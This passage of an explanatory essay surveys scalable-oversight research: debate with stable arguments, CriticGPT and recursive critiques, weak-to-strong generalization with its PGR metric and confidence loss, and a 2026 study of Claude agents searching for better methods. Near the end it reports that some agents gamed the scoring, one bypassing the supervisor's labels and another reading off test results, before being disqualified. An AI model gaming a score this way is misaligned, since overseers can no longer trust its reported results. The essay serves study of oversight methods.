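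Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, so the prover gains little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can do this in general, with computation comparable to the prover's, if each claim splits into only a few subclaims.

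The drawback is that honest provers can be sure of winning only if their argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims' probabilities have little effect on the conclusion. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a majority of all the studies still supports that finding even if nearly a sixth of them turn out to be worthless. A ten-step proof is more fragile, because a 1% chance of error at each step can add up to a 10% chance that the whole proof fails. When an honest prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them even if they are correct. Rejecting correct arguments is safer than accepting false ones, but it makes the method less useful.

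The result is entirely theoretical, and a 2026 revision corrected an error in the original definition of stability. Barnes was impressed by the formal work but did not think it solved the examples from 2020. How much the result helps depends on whether important questions usually have stable arguments, and nobody has established that yet.

### Later critics

OpenAI continued the critique work with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find bugs in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) addressed two weaknesses of the 2022 project. They trained the critic with RLHF instead of imitation alone, and they paid labelers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe them, which gave them a known flaw to check each critique against. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse. The team thanks Wu for feedback in the paper's acknowledgments.

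Labelers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had produced on its own. CriticGPT also caught more inserted bugs than labelers who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example, but it invented bugs more often than people did. Labelers working with CriticGPT were about as thorough as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary problems, mostly because they deleted some of its comments.

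McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a labeler had rated "flawless," most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second labeler who saw the critique found a substantial flaw 24% of the time. Without critiques, second labelers rated "flawless" answers similarly badly 6% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable because the critic selected the cases in the first group, though it is meant to find suspicious cases. The researchers did not train a model on the improved labels, so they did not show that critiques lead to better models.

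If critiques are hard to judge, people could judge critiques of critiques. Wen, Lou and colleagues tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) with 32 people and multiple-choice exam questions. On math, people were right 66% of the time answering alone, 83% when they first read two other people's answers, and 91% when they also read two critiques of those answers. But each stage draws on more people's work. Compared with a majority vote among critiques that took the same total effort, the last stage gained between 0 and 4 percentage points on the five tasks. Each task had only 64 questions, so one question was worth 1.6 points.

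Models gained less than people did. Qwen2.5 14B, a small model from 2024, was correct 56% of the time when it compared a right answer with a wrong one, but only 1% of the time when both answers were wrong. Current models may do considerably better, but the result shows that a critic can fail by accepting whatever it reads.

Oversight of very capable systems would also require weaker critics to help with a stronger model's work, and there is some evidence that they can. *Critique-RL* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter critic improved the answers of a 72-billion-parameter model, though less than it improved those of smaller models. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a critic trained only on programming judged a more capable model's output on a range of subjects with 64.3% accuracy, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

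In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model revise its answers after reading a weaker model's critiques. They counted a question as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. On an instruction-following test, the share solved rose from 78% to 91%. It still reached 88% when the researchers chose, where possible, a critique that had led the strong model to abandon a correct answer. Most of the gain probably came from the chance to revise, though the experiment did not test revision without a critique. The quality of the critiques mattered more on difficult science questions, where the share solved rose from 84% to 90% with ordinary critiques but fell to 83% with the bad ones.

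Bad critiques can do harm, so training methods need a way to select good ones. *EnGRICH* (2026) extracts general criteria from human-written critiques and uses them to train reward models that write their own critiques, which improved results on seven benchmarks. Jin and colleagues kept a critique for training only if the strong model's revised answer was correct and the critique was relevant. The first check requires someone to already know the correct answer, which no one does on the tasks scalable oversight is meant for.

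## From better supervision to better generalization, 2023 onward

The book and critique projects tried to improve the supervisor. Both depended on help that a person could check more easily than the task itself, and such help may not exist for some tasks. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which lists Wu as one of ten primary authors, left the supervisor weak and studied whether a strong model trained on its flawed labels would be more accurate than those labels.

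The researchers had in mind a future model that writes a million lines of code too complicated for people to follow. People would still have to label the code as safe or dangerous, and they would often be wrong. A model trained on those labels might learn their mistakes. The researchers hoped for a better result because a model that can write such code can probably already judge, to some extent, whether it does what the user asked. The labels would then only have to elicit that ability rather than teach it, and labels with many errors might be good enough.

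### Three models and a score

Since no broadly superhuman model existed to test this on, a small model took the place of the human supervisor. For each task the researchers trained three models:

1. **The weak supervisor** is a small model trained on correct answers. It then labels new examples, making some mistakes.
2. **The strong student** is a larger model trained on the weak supervisor's labels.
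3. **The strong ceiling** is the same larger model trained on correct answers, to show how well it can do the task.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between the first model and the third that the student covers:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1.

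The models all came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computation in its initial training as the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor was a model from this family with roughly GPT-2's ability.

| Task | Gap recovered with weak labels alone | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, converted to yes-or-no questions | About half, with a GPT-2-level supervisor and GPT-4 as the student | A "confidence loss": nearly 80% |
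| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | From near zero with the smallest supervisors to over 40% when the two models were close in size | Bootstrapping through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT response labelers preferred | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the responses: 10 to 20 points more |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting. Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tasks but less in chess, where students with very weak supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model with no training on puzzles.

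Bootstrapping splits one large step into several small ones. The smallest model labels puzzles for a slightly larger model, which labels new puzzles for a larger one still. With two intermediate models, chess accuracy kept rising as the student got larger, where it had previously leveled off. The same method helped only a little on the language tasks and did nothing for reward modeling.

The reward modeling result was the worst of the three and matters most for alignment, because it bears directly on RLHF. Extra training on the responses, without the labelers' preferences, raised PGR somewhat. Adding early stopping at the best moment raised it to 30–40%, but the researchers needed the correct answers to find that moment. They concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

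They also measured only how accurately the reward models predicted preferences, and did not train a model against those reward models. Even a PGR near 1 would therefore leave the problem of over-optimization unsolved.

### Letting the student disagree

A student that fitted its supervisor's labels perfectly, on unlimited data, would copy every error and have a PGR of zero. Real training stops well short of that, but the researchers saw signs of this copying. In reward modeling, when the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data.

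The confidence loss counters this by training the student partly on its own predictions:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

Here f is the student's probability that the answer is yes, f_w is the supervisor's, and f̂ is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its target. The weight α starts at zero, so the student learns mostly from the supervisor's labels at first. Over the first fifth of training, α rises to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

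The formula is equivalent to training the student toward a single mixed target, (1 − α) · f_w + α · f̂. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 80%. Ordinary training pulls the student down toward 30%. With α at 0.75, and the student's 80% rounded up to 1, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5%, so the student's estimate stays close to where it was. The same would happen if the student were confident and wrong, so the method helps only if the student is usually right when its confident estimates differ from the supervisor's.

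With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a 2024 talk, also called *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Collin Burns and Pavel Izmailov put the GPT-2-level supervisor's accuracy at about 62% and GPT-4's ceiling at about 90%. With those endpoints, the student's accuracy would rise from roughly 69% to 84%.

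The loss slightly hurt smaller student models, lowered performance on two or three of the 22 datasets, and did not help with reward modeling. It also adjusts the rounding cutoff so that half of each batch counts as yes, which suits balanced yes-or-no questions but is impractical for tasks with many possible answers.

A separate test somewhat supports the idea that weak labels bring out existing knowledge. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on correct answers. The probes were right 72% of the time on average on the original strong models and 78% on models already trained on weak labels. Strong models fully trained on correct answers were right 82% of the time. Training on weak labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the models' internal activity. The probes were also noticeably more accurate than the weakly trained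 models' own answers, so some of the knowledge in those models was not reaching their output.

### Where the analogy may fail

The researchers named two differences between their experiment and the real problem that could make the results too optimistic. One is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so a superhuman model trained on human labels might learn to answer as a labeler would, mistakes included. The models in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting smaller models, and the larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than the smaller students did.

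To test an extreme case, the researchers made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. The setup is artificial, but I think this is the most worrying result in the paper, because almost all the generalization disappeared once the errors became easy to copy.

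The kind of error matters too. The researchers made several sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places. Students could not predict random errors and often kept improving throughout training, but when the errors fell on the longest questions, they learned the pattern quickly. Human errors can easily follow a pattern too. In 2019, labelers rewarded copied sentences consistently enough that a model learned to copy.

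The other difference is that the models' training text probably contained human answers to many of the test questions, or to similar ones, whereas superhuman knowledge would not be written down anywhere. The tested knowledge may therefore have been unusually easy to elicit. On many tasks, showing the largest models five solved examples in the prompt worked about as well as training them further.

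As a partial answer, the researchers had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, label photographs for a newer model that had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, the newer model 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42. So a weak supervisor can elicit knowledge that a model never saw stated. But people can name the objects in photographs, so the experiment does not show that the same holds for knowledge people lack.

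### Combining the two approaches

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes generalization as complementary to scalable oversight. Critiques and other assistance can improve the labels, and generalization can then make up for some of the remaining errors. In the example above, the supervisor scored 60% and the student scored 70%, a PGR of 0.5. If critiques raised the supervisor's score to 70% and PGR stayed the same, the student would reach 75%.

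PGR might change, however. On the language tasks it was higher with stronger supervisors, and if that held here, the combination would be more valuable. But critiques might mostly remove careless slips and leave the mistakes that all labelers make for the same reason. A student learns those mistakes more easily, so PGR could fall even as the labels improved. The 2023 experiments did not test this.

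Another way to combine better supervision with better generalization would be to have people label the tasks they can judge with help, and rely on the model to generalize to harder ones. The evidence for this is mixed. Large models trained only on easy language examples with correct answers often did well across the full range of difficulty. Models trained only on easy chess puzzles improved on average, but did no better on hard puzzles than models with no puzzle training.

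The paper adopts a plan that Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, had published earlier in 2023. The team would align the first model able to do alignment research, using whichever methods scaled best. Candidates included RLHF, critiques and weak-to-strong generalization. The team would check the result by trying to provoke bad behavior and by studying the model's internals, and then have the model work on aligning more capable systems. Leike, John Schulman and Wu had set out a similar goal in 2022, but their plan relied much more on assisted evaluation.

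The researchers wrote that ideally they would elicit a superhuman model's judgment of safety or honesty reliably enough to use it as a reward model. A more modest possibility was to ask the model questions by hand, such as whether some code contained a security hole. Either way, they would need to know whether the generalization had worked, and they could not compute PGR on tasks where nobody had correct answers. They listed estimating the error without labels as an open question. Assisted evaluation could help by letting people spot-check the model's answers, at least where the assistance is good enough for people to judge them.

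### Claude agents and the search for a higher PGR

In 2026 Anthropic tested whether AI agents could find better weak-to-strong methods on their own. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 ran experiments, shared their findings on a forum, and sent ideas to a server that returned a performance gap recovered (PGR) score for each. The student was a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and the supervisor was an older Qwen model with 0.5 billion.

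Two researchers spent seven days improving four methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat dataset. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, or 800 hours of work in total, at a cost of about $18,000. They did best when each started from a different suggestion, even a vague one. Without different starting suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas but still nearly tripled the researchers' score. Prescribing a step-by-step workflow badly hurt their progress.

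The agents' best method carried over well to math, with a PGR of 0.94, and less well to coding, with 0.47. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on math but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. It tried only one idea and scored it in a simple way, so the result is weak evidence about whether such methods can work on large models. Still, Anthropic noted that the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and datasets they were given. The OpenAI team had guarded against this in 2023 by setting aside GPT-4 and about half of its language datasets while developing its methods.

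Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and had the student pick that answer. On a coding task, an agent found that it could run the code on some tests and read off the result. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries.

The math trick shows a weakness in PGR as a measure of alignment. A method can score well without using the supervisor's labels at all, but in alignment those labels are how the model learns what people want. The confidence loss raises a milder version of the same concern. A strong model that overrules its supervisor on a factual question may know better, but if the question is about what people want, its confident disagreement may be what training should correct.

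The agents also had a server that could score every idea, and most alignment research has no equivalent. Anthropic suggested that better weak-to-strong methods might eventually help train agents to judge less well-defined work, such as how to scope a research project. It also expected the main difficulty to shift from producing ideas to evaluating them. If so, automated research would make the problem Wu studied in earlier papers more urgent, because people would have far more work to judge.

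### Wu's public record since 2023

In 2023, Wu also co-wrote *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, an OpenAI study whose first author is Steven Bills. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* cites it as an example of interpretability research that could help check whether a trained model is aligned.

Going by Goldman's list of departures, at least five of the weak-to-strong paper's twelve authors had left OpenAI by late August 2024: Wu, Burns, Leike, Sutskever and Jan Hendrik Kirchner. OpenAI had dissolved the superalignment team that May. Leike said publicly that safety had taken second place to products, but Goldman gives no reason for Wu's departure.

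In April 2025 Wu was among twelve former OpenAI employees who asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, according to Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*. William Saunders, first author of the critique paper, was another. The brief accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots. The judge denied the request, writing that the brief made factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues then before the court. The brief is evidence of Wu's views on how OpenAI should be governed, but not on training methods.

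A limited search found no later statement by Wu on oversight and no current employer. The closest thing to a personal statement of aims is an earlier, undated résumé from Wu's time at OpenAI, in which Wu expressed a broad interest in training AI systems that are "honest and kind to humans" and "assistive systems that make humans smarter or wiser."
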